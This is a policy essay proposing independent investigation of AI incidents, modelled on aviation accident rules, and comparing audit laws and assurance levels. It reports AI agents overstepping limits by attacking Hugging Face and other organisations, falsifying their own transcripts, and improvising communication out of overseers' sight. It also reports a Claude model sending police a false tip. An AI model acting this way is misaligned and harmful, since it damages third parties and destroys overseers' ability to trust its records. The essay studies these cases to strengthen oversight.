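Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the international rules for investigating air accidents. Normally, the country where an aircraft crashed investigates. Its investigators must be independent of its aviation authorities and of anyone else who could interfere, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from IFALPA, the international pilots' federation. They produce a preliminary report on the facts within 30 days and a public final report within 12 months. If they need longer, they publish a statement on each anniversary of the accident.

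Investigators stay separate from the regulator because the regulator's own mistakes may have contributed to the accident. The FAA, for example, had certified the Boeing 737 MAX, so it could not credibly have investigated that decision.

Other countries can take part, including the one where the manufacturer is based. A country that lost citizens may send an expert to visit the scene, see the facts the investigators release and receive the final report, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*.

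The only aim of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) reprints the annex, which states that it is "not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability". Witnesses are more likely to admit a mistake to someone who isn't trying to punish them. Investigators therefore withhold records such as interviews from other uses, unless the proper authority decides that disclosure matters more. Courts and prosecutors can still hold people responsible, but they have to run their own inquiries.

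Countries do not always follow these rules. ICAO, the UN agency responsible for the annex, acknowledged in March 2026 that some countries had stopped investigations or handed them to other bodies, so the final report came late or never. The lawyers Stovold, Wilson and Bond (2026) argue that an unpublished report may itself be a safety failure, because nobody else can learn from it.

ICAO responded with changes that apply from November 2028. They make clear that investigators must get unrestricted access to all the evidence without delay. New guidance also suggests that a country with a conflict of interest could hand the investigation to another country or invite outside observers. This is only a suggestion, so a government with something to hide can still decline.

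### Borrowing experts from the manufacturer

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, cannot employ a specialist on every engine and flight computer, so it brings in outside experts through what it calls the party system. The NTSB's lead investigator invites organisations whose products or staff were involved, such as the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union, to send technical experts. The Federal Aviation Administration has a right to take part, but lawyers and insurers are not allowed to.

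The experts join working groups led by NTSB staff and help collect the facts. They can submit their own written opinion of the cause, but the NTSB does the analysis and writes the report. Each party promises not to release information about the investigation without permission.

The research organisation RAND studied this system for the NTSB and published its full findings in 2000 as *Safety in the Skies*. RAND pointed out that the companies best able to help are often the ones the victims' families will sue. It wanted the NTSB to keep the system but draw more on independent experts, such as those at universities and government laboratories.

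The NTSB enforced the rules against Boeing in 2024. That January, a panel called a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the NTSB made Boeing a party to the investigation. In June, a Boeing executive told journalists details that the NTSB had not released and offered opinions about the cause. In response, the NTSB stopped sharing information with Boeing and barred the company from questioning witnesses at the public hearing, though Boeing remained a party. The NTSB also objected that Boeing had described the investigation as a search for the person responsible for the work.

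The sanction was credible because the NTSB could subpoena Boeing's records and continue investigating without the company's goodwill. It still could not recover everything, because Boeing could find no record of the work on the door plug and security video from the factory had been overwritten.

An AI accident investigator would need the developer's engineers even more than the NTSB needs Boeing's, since hardly anyone else understands the systems. The NTSB's arrangement is a good model because the engineers contribute their knowledge but don't control the conclusions.

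### Three visits to OpenAI

OpenAI chose its own investigators after the attack on Hugging Face in July. The team, from METR and Redwood, worked unpaid. It reached an agreement with the company on 29 July, 16 days after the attack ended, and started work that evening.

Of the seven questions listed in the agreement, six resembled questions METR had already published for such cases, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The list left out three subjects METR had proposed: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and both how training had produced the behaviour and how it could be corrected. The reviewers could therefore reconstruct what the agents did, but much of the cause was outside the review's scope.

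OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. The reviewers did not examine similar behaviour during training in May, or the agents' later break-in to more of OpenAI's systems. They were not asked to judge OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes.

They interviewed nine researchers in some depth but could not search OpenAI's systems directly. They also could not query the model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had shut it down, even for its own researchers. They had to rely on transcripts that OpenAI supplied.

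To check how complete the transcripts were, the reviewers took a random sample of the agents' messages during their second visit, picked out the 15 that concerned the attack, and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They found only 3. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the reviewers already had. This time the reviewers traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them and linked another six to a particular agent.

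This is probably the most useful technique in the report for future investigators. A company can leave out important records without meaning to, and investigators can use this check to find the gap without ever having seen the missing files. They need a second set of records to compare with the first.

The reviewers listed several things they could not establish. Agents had falsified short passages in at least 96 transcripts. The falsifications the reviewers found were all small and obvious, but they might have missed subtler ones. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and the same model was behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. They noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

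An investigator should avoid this by using a model from another developer. OpenAI would not want to send its logs to a competitor, but the investigator could run an open-weight model on a computer inside OpenAI's offices.

OpenAI could redact anything in METR's report that was not already public. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR had the right to say at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not mention, and it stated that OpenAI had not. OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. The report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own, which METR had not seen in advance.

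### Anthropic's first explanation

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic first conducted its own review of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, attributed them mainly to a misconfiguration that had left a test connected to the internet.

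Anthropic conducted this review with Irregular, the company that had built the tests. Irregular knew the tests best, but it also had an obvious stake in how the review explained what happened. The NTSB would have treated Irregular as a party to the investigation.

The July account was incomplete. In August, while collecting transcripts to give to METR, Anthropic came across runs that its search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious as these four.

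Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had written that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September it thought that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It admitted that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about what they believed. In July, Anthropic had also found it somewhat reassuring that one model stopped when it recognised a real target. When Anthropic reran that case from earlier points, the model usually went on attacking.

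Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these corrections. They are also a good reason not to leave an investigation to the company involved, since Anthropic's first explanation was more flattering to it than the corrected one. The fourth incident became known only because an outsider was about to look at the files.

METR's own inquiry has better terms than the one at OpenAI. METR can look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may give it confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only with Anthropic's consent, though the company has said it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

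METR was slow to start, however. Anthropic was talking to METR about a review in July but was still only planning one a month later, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Under Annex 13, the preliminary report would have been due by then.

### The 2026 reviews beside Annex 13

| Condition | Annex 13 | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
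| Who starts the inquiry | The country where the accident happened | OpenAI, by invitation | Anthropic, first alone and then by inviting METR |
| Independence | An authority separate from regulator and industry | No fee, but METR wanted to keep OpenAI's goodwill | None at first, then METR |
| Scope | Whatever is needed to prevent another accident | Seven agreed questions within dates that OpenAI set | All four incidents, and transcripts from other periods |
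| Evidence | Unrestricted access without delay | Transcripts that OpenAI supplied in stages, and no access to the main model | Wide access to transcripts and staff |
| Time | Preliminary report in 30 days, final report normally within 12 months | Parts of six days on site, and a report six weeks after the attack | Eight weeks, with extensions by agreement |
| Blame | Not part of the inquiry | Not among the questions | Anthropic called its July review "blameless" |
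| Publication | Public final report | Public, with redactions by OpenAI | Anthropic published its own findings in July and September |

The AI reviews do well on speed. Six weeks is very quick for a public report on a complicated accident, and a law should not make a year's wait routine. The most serious difference, shown in the first row, is that there would have been no outside review without OpenAI's invitation.

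Redaction could also become a bigger problem than it was in August. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers about the redactions, but an accident report with so much missing would teach other developers little.

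### Powers an AI investigator would need

METR has proposed that investigators of such incidents also look for the root cause, according to The Decoder. They would ask whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedy would work. METR expects a narrower inquiry to establish the basic facts first, followed by a full one lasting weeks or months. Brundage and colleagues likewise want serious incidents to trigger an outside review.

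A developer can refuse such requests as long as they have no legal force. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained that Anthropic had not released the logs he had asked for and had not fully answered most of his questions, but he could not demand the files on his own authority. Some laws require developers to report serious incidents, but a right to receive reports is much weaker than a power to investigate the incidents.

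An AI investigator would need a law that lets it:

- open an inquiry without an invitation whenever a model has harmed people or systems outside the developer;
- order the developer to preserve the logs, the training records and the exact version of the model, starting on the day of the accident;
- copy the evidence directly and run the model in isolation;
- question staff in private and compel answers, with penalties for an employer that retaliates;
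- hire its own experts and buy its own computing, from a budget that developers cannot withdraw;
- decide what to publish, with a first report after 30 days.

It should also be separate from whoever regulates AI and from the organisations that test models. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. The institute was open about it, but an evaluator whose test has gone wrong is in the same position as Irregular. An organisation whose systems were attacked, such as Hugging Face, should have the right to see the facts and comment on them, much as a country does when its citizens die in a crash.

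The rule against blame needs more care, since it works in aviation partly because regulators and courts deal with blame separately, and AI has few regulators that could. US courts may not admit an NTSB report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but victims' families can still use the underlying facts. An AI law should likewise keep the investigators' report out of such lawsuits but let the parties use the facts. If it kept the logs secret as well as the interviews, a company whose systems an AI agent had damaged might never be able to prove its case.

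Until there is such a law, an organiser can put some of this into the contract for a test. The contract should name an outside investigator in advance and give that person the right to publish. It should also require everyone to stop testing and delete nothing if an agent gets out of the test environment, and require the organiser to tell the affected organisation within a day.

### Wreckage in a field and logs on a server

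A developer could object that the comparison with aviation is unfair because aircraft wreckage is in public view, while a model's logs are the company's private property and contain its trade secrets.

The argument from ownership is weak, because wreckage and flight recorders also belong to somebody, usually the airline or its insurer, and the NTSB takes custody of what it needs and then gives it back. US law also protects sensitive evidence without excluding the investigators. The NTSB cannot publish the recording of a crew's voices, but it can publish a transcript of the relevant parts. It can disclose a trade secret to the public to protect health and safety, normally after hearing the company's objections. An AI investigator could work under similar rules.

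A better reason to doubt the comparison is that AI incidents can go unnoticed, whereas an airliner crash is widely known within hours. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic overlooked the January incident for about seven months. If a developer doesn't search its logs, or doesn't keep them, there may be nothing to investigate.

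But this is a reason to make developers' duties stricter than those in aviation. Developers should have to keep the logs of risky tests for a fixed period, perhaps two years, and search them regularly. They should also store a copy that neither the model nor the team running the test can change. The falsified transcripts at OpenAI are a good reason to require this, since a model, unlike an aircraft, may be able to edit its own records.

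### Why pilots confided in NASA

Investigators arrive after an accident, but somebody has often seen the danger earlier. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

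In 1975 the FAA invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report such near misses and promised not to punish most of those who did. Few trusted the offer, because the same agency could suspend their licences. So the FAA asked NASA, which could not punish anyone, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and has since received well over a million reports.

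A pilot fills in a form that has her name and contact details on a separate strip. At least two analysts read the report, and one may call her for details. NASA then date-stamps the strip, returns it to her and keeps no copy. It also removes anything else that could identify her, such as the airline and the exact time, before putting the report in a public database. If the danger is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever can deal with it.

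The FAA cannot use the report itself against the pilot. If it learns of her mistake another way, it can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if she submitted her report within ten days, did not break the rule on purpose and has had no violation in the past five years. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names included.

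The number of reports does not show how often something happens. Reporting is voluntary, several people may describe the same flight, and a pilot who thinks a controller noticed her mistake has more reason to report it than one who thinks it went unnoticed.

The same would be true of AI. Suppose one developer has 100 near misses in a year and its staff report 60% of them, while another has 500 and its staff report 5%. The first will have 60 reports and the second 25. Ranking developers by the number of reports would penalize the first, although it had a fifth as many near misses and its staff were more honest about them.

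### Near misses at AI developers

OpenAI had its own warning before the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR, agents put so much load on an internal system on 4 July that it failed. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests and replaced the system. OpenAI said the replacement erased the messages agents had been leaving for one another. On 7 July it approved a restart, and within two days agents were exchanging messages again. Several researchers told METR that the models had been improvising ways to communicate since at least May.

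A confidential report in May might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI's staff already knew about the behaviour. But it could have warned other developers, as a shared report could have warned TWA. Smaller events, like those that pilots report to NASA, are worth collecting too. In October Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had sent the police a false tip about a murder and that its agents had filed 20 incomplete visa applications, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. Anthropic considered these cases less serious than the break-ins.

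An AI version would need a host that neither regulates developers nor depends on them for money or access. A university could host it with public funding if it hired analysts who understood the reports well enough to ask good questions. Employees, testers and evaluators should all be able to use it.

NASA's system would need to change for AI. A promise from the regulator is enough to protect a pilot, who mostly fears the regulator, but an engineer at an AI developer is more likely to fear her employer, especially after OpenAI dismissed three people who had worked on safety. The law would have to forbid employers from punishing people for reporting, and it would have to override any confidentiality agreement that prevented them from reporting. Like the FAA's waiver, this protection should cover honest mistakes but not deliberate harm.

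Removing names would also protect people less well than it does in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but perhaps only eight people worked on a particular training run, so their employer could easily guess who wrote the report. The host could wait until it had similar reports from two or three developers and publish them as one account. If the danger was too urgent to wait, it could immediately warn every developer, describing the fault without saying where it occurred.

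## Judging whether an exercise was independent

Most people will only read about red-teaming exercises, and they will have to decide how much it tells them that independent experts tested a model. Several laws and official agreements now use the word "independent" for people who evaluate AI, but its meaning differs considerably among them.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate and red-team those models, but lets them do this in-house. A stricter rule is in the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act.

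The code requires a signatory to bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as run its own tests, with two exceptions. The signatory does not need independent evaluators if the new model is at least as safe as one whose risks it has already assessed. It also does not need them if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

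The second exception could help a developer that makes an unattractive offer. If it offers one week of access under a strict confidentiality agreement, it may well get no suitable applicants.

The Act also lets the European Commission demand access to a model, which no invited evaluator can do. If a developer's documents are not enough to determine whether the developer complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses.

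### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first US state to require an outside audit in a law on powerful AI. California and New York have similar laws without that requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's legislature had passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

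The audit rule in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and, from January 2028, hire an auditor every year to check that they comply with the Act, including by following their own plans.

The Act defines independence mainly by money. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have "a financial interest in the other party", and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must also report any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit. But the Act doesn't bar auditors who have a job offer from the developer or who worked there until last month. It also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture, which sells services built on Claude,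 could audit Anthropic.

An Illinois audit is also not a red-teaming exercise, because an auditor could complete it by reading documents and interviewing staff, without attacking the model. If a developer writes an undemanding plan and follows it, the auditor will have little to report.

The strongest clause, on access, requires the developer to give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents it has published with redactions. The developer can require the auditor to read these on its premises and can restrict note-taking, but it can't withhold them. METR and Apollo have no such legal right at Anthropic and OpenAI.

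The law protects safety staff who take a serious concern to state or federal officials, or to certain colleagues. It does not protect staff who take one to the auditor, although auditors are the outsiders most likely to ask about such concerns.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must describe and justify them. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The Act does not appoint anyone to decide whether a redaction was necessary.

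### California's register of auditors

California took the opposite approach in September 2026 by regulating auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. The law, reprinted in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires anyone carrying out a "covered AI audit" from January 2029 to register with the state first. The term means an audit of the controls a developer needs to comply with state law, so it would usually exclude a voluntary red-teaming exercise.

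The law's definition of independence is much fuller than the one in Illinois. An auditor may not have any interest or relationship, financial or otherwise, that would "reasonably be expected to impair" independence or objectivity. A reasonable fee doesn't count as one. The law then adds some specific rules:

- Auditors may not evaluate a system that they helped to design, build or run.
- Nobody on an audit may seek, discuss or accept a job with the developer while it is going on.
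- Nobody may work on an audit if, in the previous 12 months, they had an important role at the developer in the subject of the audit.

These rules would settle some of the disputes over AI evaluators. If Bak-Coleman is right that someone working on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job at Anthropic, that person could not have worked on a covered audit. Goodfire could not audit the training run it is helping OpenAI debug. The general rule would probably disqualify Accenture because of its sales partnership with Anthropic.

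An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit. The final law's restriction applies only during the audit, so an auditor can apply for a job with the developer within days of signing a favourable report. The law also treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow those of their own profession.

The auditor gives the report to the developer, and the law doesn't require anybody to publish it. The law does require the report to describe what the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in the evidence or access. Organisers of public exercises should adopt the same requirement.

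CIO Dive reported that the governor signed a companion law, SB 813, on the same day. The law requires a state agency to write rules for choosing and regulating the organisations that verify AI systems, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

### The White House accord

President Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page accord on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories' companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended but did not sign.

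The accord sets out four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do and stops them from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the problems get fixed.

Sending the evaluator's findings to the board is better than sending them only to the managers responsible. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no standard method. In both outlets' accounts, it also has no requirement to publish anything and no test of whether an evaluator is independent. A company could therefore meet the third layer by hiring a friendly consultant and showing the report only to its board.

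The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could later become law. Who attends those meetings matters, because without outside participants, the companies under evaluation would define what counts as an independent evaluator.

### The four texts side by side

| | EU code and AI Act | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of effect | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Compulsory registration from January 2029 | 29 September 2026 |
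| Who picks the evaluator | The developer, though the Commission can appoint its own experts | The developer | Whoever orders the audit, normally the developer | The developer |
| What must become public | Summaries of the safety plan and the report on the model, where these help to assess or reduce serious risks | A summary and a redacted audit report | The register of auditors, but no audit reports | Nothing |
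| Which incidents the developer must report | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | None under this law | None |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | None |

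Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms the 2028 start for audits in Illinois.

In all four columns, the developer normally picks the evaluator. The Gujarat experiment suggests this is a serious weakness. Even where official rules require an "independent" evaluator, the developer may therefore have been able to shop for a lenient one.

The penalties also differ greatly. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million, while the maximum for a first violation in Illinois would be $1 million, or 0.005% of turnover. A developer that expected very bad audit results might find it cheaper to skip the audit and pay the fine.

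### What the incident rules would catch

A separate California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, already requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. Illinois sets a shorter normal limit of 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened.

The short deadline matters less than the definition. In Illinois, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

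1. Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true, which in this Act means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

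The attack on Hugging Face would probably not qualify under the first three, since nobody reported deaths, injuries or damage on that scale. It might qualify under the fourth, because OpenAI's agents falsified passages in their own transcripts during a test of hacking skill, not deception. But OpenAI could deny that this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The EU code seems more likely to cover such an attack, because it gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

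The public will learn little even from reports that reach the state. Illinois exempts incident reports from its freedom of information law, and its emergency management agency will publish anonymised, combined information once a year, starting by January 2029. NASA hides pilots' names so that they will volunteer reports. Illinois has much less reason to hide developers' names, because the law already requires them to report.

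### The FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering a bill that could largely replace the state laws. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would require large developers to publish information about their models, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 with support from both parties.

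The bill was still far from becoming law that autumn. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a full House vote in December.

The bill grew out of a June discussion draft, which gives some idea of how the audits might work. Under the draft, large developers would have hired a licensed auditor every six months and faced fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office, would have certified the auditors. Developers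 would have had 15 days to report an incident, five times as long as Illinois allows. The sponsors changed the text before introducing the bill, so these details may not all have survived.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed this model of licensed verifiers, praises the bill for letting verifiers compete and allowing the government to revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails in practice. Competition may well produce better tests, but it may also produce easier ones if developers hire the verifiers. The threat of losing a licence did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest. A federal law would do more for independence if the government assigned a licensed verifier to each developer.

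### Four levels of assurance

Legal definitions set out who may evaluate a developer, but not how much confidence the result deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose rating that confidence with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which range from a few weeks of testing one system to continuous checks on a whole company.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can see | What the audit can find | What it would miss |
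|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks, $300,000–$600,000 | The model through an interface, with filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in the paperwork | Practice that differs from the paperwork, and anything the company hides |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Deeper access to several systems, samples of logs, records of decisions, and staff | Carelessness, and favourable results that the company picked out | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
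| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Any model, record or decision | Most corner-cutting and concealment | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Everything, including the computer hardware | Deliberate deception, even a fairly small secret training run | Only entirely new ways of cheating and unknown flaws in trusted tools |

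The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, the auditor largely believes what staff say about training and safeguards. At AAL-2, the auditor checks samples directly, repeats some of the company's own tests and confirms that the audited model is the one customers use. At AAL-3, the auditor can investigate a suspicion anywhere in the company. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that the company is trying hard to cheat, as inspectors do when they verify an arms control treaty.

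In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become possible in the first half of the year if developers and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect secrets. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible for now, but thought they might become possible in early and late 2027, respectively, if serious investment began soon.

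METR's work inside Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2. The team can't examine everything, so it falls short of AAL-3.

Labeling public reports with the scale would clearly distinguish "We found no evidence of danger in three weeks of prompting" from "We repeated the company's own tests and got the same results." Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change, because a finding can become misleading within days or weeks of an update.

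An audit can reach a high level without being independent, however. Auditors at AAL-1 face only light rules on conflicts of interest, and AAL-2 adds cooling-off periods and limits on depending on one client. AAL-3 is the first level that requires the money to come from someone other than the company. A firm that the developer chose and paid could therefore carry out a thorough AAL-2 audit. Nobody can yet stop an auditor from overstating its own level, either. Brundage and colleagues want one body to accredit auditors and another, with government backing, to discipline them.

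### Four arrangements compared

The six points at which a developer can steer a result give a more direct test of independence. The table below applies them to four real arrangements:

- DEF CON 31, the 2023 exercise at which conference visitors attacked eight models.
- OpenAI's 2025 biology bounty for GPT-5, which paid for a single prompt that defeated its safeguards on ten questions.
- The 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and its American counterpart, before Anthropic released an upgraded version.
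- METR's team inside Anthropic, which began work in October 2026.

"Developer" means the developer could decide the matter alone. "Shared" means the developer and somebody else both had some control. "Independent" means the developer had no significant say.

| Point | DEF CON 31 | OpenAI's biology bounty | UK institute's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Independent: about 2,200 conference visitors | Developer: OpenAI invited testers and approved applicants | Independent: staff of two government institutes | Shared: Anthropic invited METR, and the six people work for METR |
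| Money | Shared: testers were volunteers, but Nvidia, which had a model in the test, gave prizes, and nobody published the full costs | Developer: OpenAI paid, and only for success | Independent: public money | Shared: METR takes no fee but makes heavy use of free model credits |
| Scope | Shared: the organisers wrote the tasks, for models that developers had offered | Developer: one subject, ten questions and one kind of attack | Independent: the institutes ran their own tests of biology, hacking, software development and safeguards | Shared: METR can cover risks, incidents and practices, within terms that it agreed with Anthropic |
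| Access | Developer: a chat window on whichever version each company supplied | Developer: the product with its safeguards on | Developer: early access that no law required | Developer: nearly an employee's access, but by invitation |
| Grading | Independent: the organisers judged the entries | Developer: OpenAI judged the entries | Independent: the institutes scored their own tests | Independent: METR reaches its own conclusions |
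| Publication | Shared: the organisers published a report, but it did not rank the developers | Developer: testers signed a non-disclosure agreement | Shared: the institutes published a joint report about a month after release, but not their agreements with Anthropic | Shared: Anthropic can redact narrow categories, and METR can object in public |

Some of these ratings are debatable. METR could probably do without free credits for a while, so rating its funding "shared" may be too harsh. The rating for the British test's publication reflects how little outsiders know about the terms of the agreements. If they gave Anthropic no right to remove anything, "independent" would be correct.

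The access row has the same entry in every column, although METR sees far more than visitors to DEF CON did, because the row records who controls access rather than how much evaluators can see. Press reports about embedded evaluators tend to mention only how much they can see. Control over access will work differently for Illinois's auditors from 2028, and already does for experts appointed by the European Commission.

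### Why the ratings do not add up to a score

Ranking the arrangements by giving two points for each "independent" and one for each "shared" could be misleading. A test with independent people, money, scope, access and grading would score 10 out of 12, higher than every arrangement in the table, even if the developer could suppress the report and the public might never hear of the test.

The real cases have similar weaknesses. Suppose Anthropic had given the two institutes a version of Claude with stricter filters than the one it later sold. The institutes' staff, budget and grading would have stayed independent, and they would have published an honest report on a model that customers could not use. There is no sign that this happened, but a reader could not have detected it from the five other ratings.

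The DEF CON exercise had thousands of testers who owed the developers nothing, but the published report didn't show which chatbots were easier to fool. That omission mattered to a customer choosing between two of them, but hardly mattered to a researcher who wanted to know what kinds of attack work on models in general. Readers should therefore decide what they want to know, then first check the part of the exercise that could keep them from finding out.

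A developer's control over an exercise is mainly a reason to doubt good news about safety. OpenAI controlled every stage of its bounty, so an announcement that nobody had won would have been weak evidence that the safeguards were strong. But OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing result, so announcing a winner would have been good evidence that the safeguards could fail.

### Warning signs in a report

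Readers can often spot a problem without knowing much about AI. The easiest sign to notice is a missing list of exclusions. Every test leaves something out, so if a report mentions no limits, its writers either hid them or never considered them. By the standard of California's rule, readers should expect a report to list what the testers planned to examine but didn't, and what they asked for but didn't get.

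When a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst about the missing evidence, as financial auditors may do. Readers can do the same. A report shouldn't reassure anyone about training if it says that the developer refused to give testers the training records they asked for.

A missing statement of ties is hard to interpret, because the evaluators may have no ties or may not have been asked about them. A useful statement names who chose the evaluators, who paid them, and which of them have worked for the developer or hope to. Simply stating that "the evaluators are independent" provides none of this information. Disclosing awkward ties is a better sign than silence, although it can make an honest evaluator look worse than one who disclosed nothing.

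Results just inside a limit, like the pollution readings in Gujarat, are also suspicious, especially when they recur over several tests. If a developer delays the release of any model that helps with more than 20% of dangerous tasks, and four models in a row score 18% or 19%, someone should repeat the tests.

The last sign is an evaluator's failure to ever publish an unfavourable finding, which a reader can see only by looking at several reports together. Such an evaluator may be unlucky, unskilled or too friendly. Suppose an honest test of a typical model would produce a serious criticism 20% of the time. The chance of no criticism in three tests is 0.8^3, or about 51%, so three clean reports are weak evidence of a problem. The chance of none in twelve tests is 0.8^12, or about 7%.

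An evaluator with twelve clean reports on one developer is not necessarily biased. The developer's models may be unusually safe, or the evaluator may specialise in a subject where problems are rare. There may also have been other tests that nobody published. A reader or journalist can ask the evaluator how many tests it has completed for that developer and how many became public. If it completed twenty and only twelve became public, they can ask what happened in the other eight.
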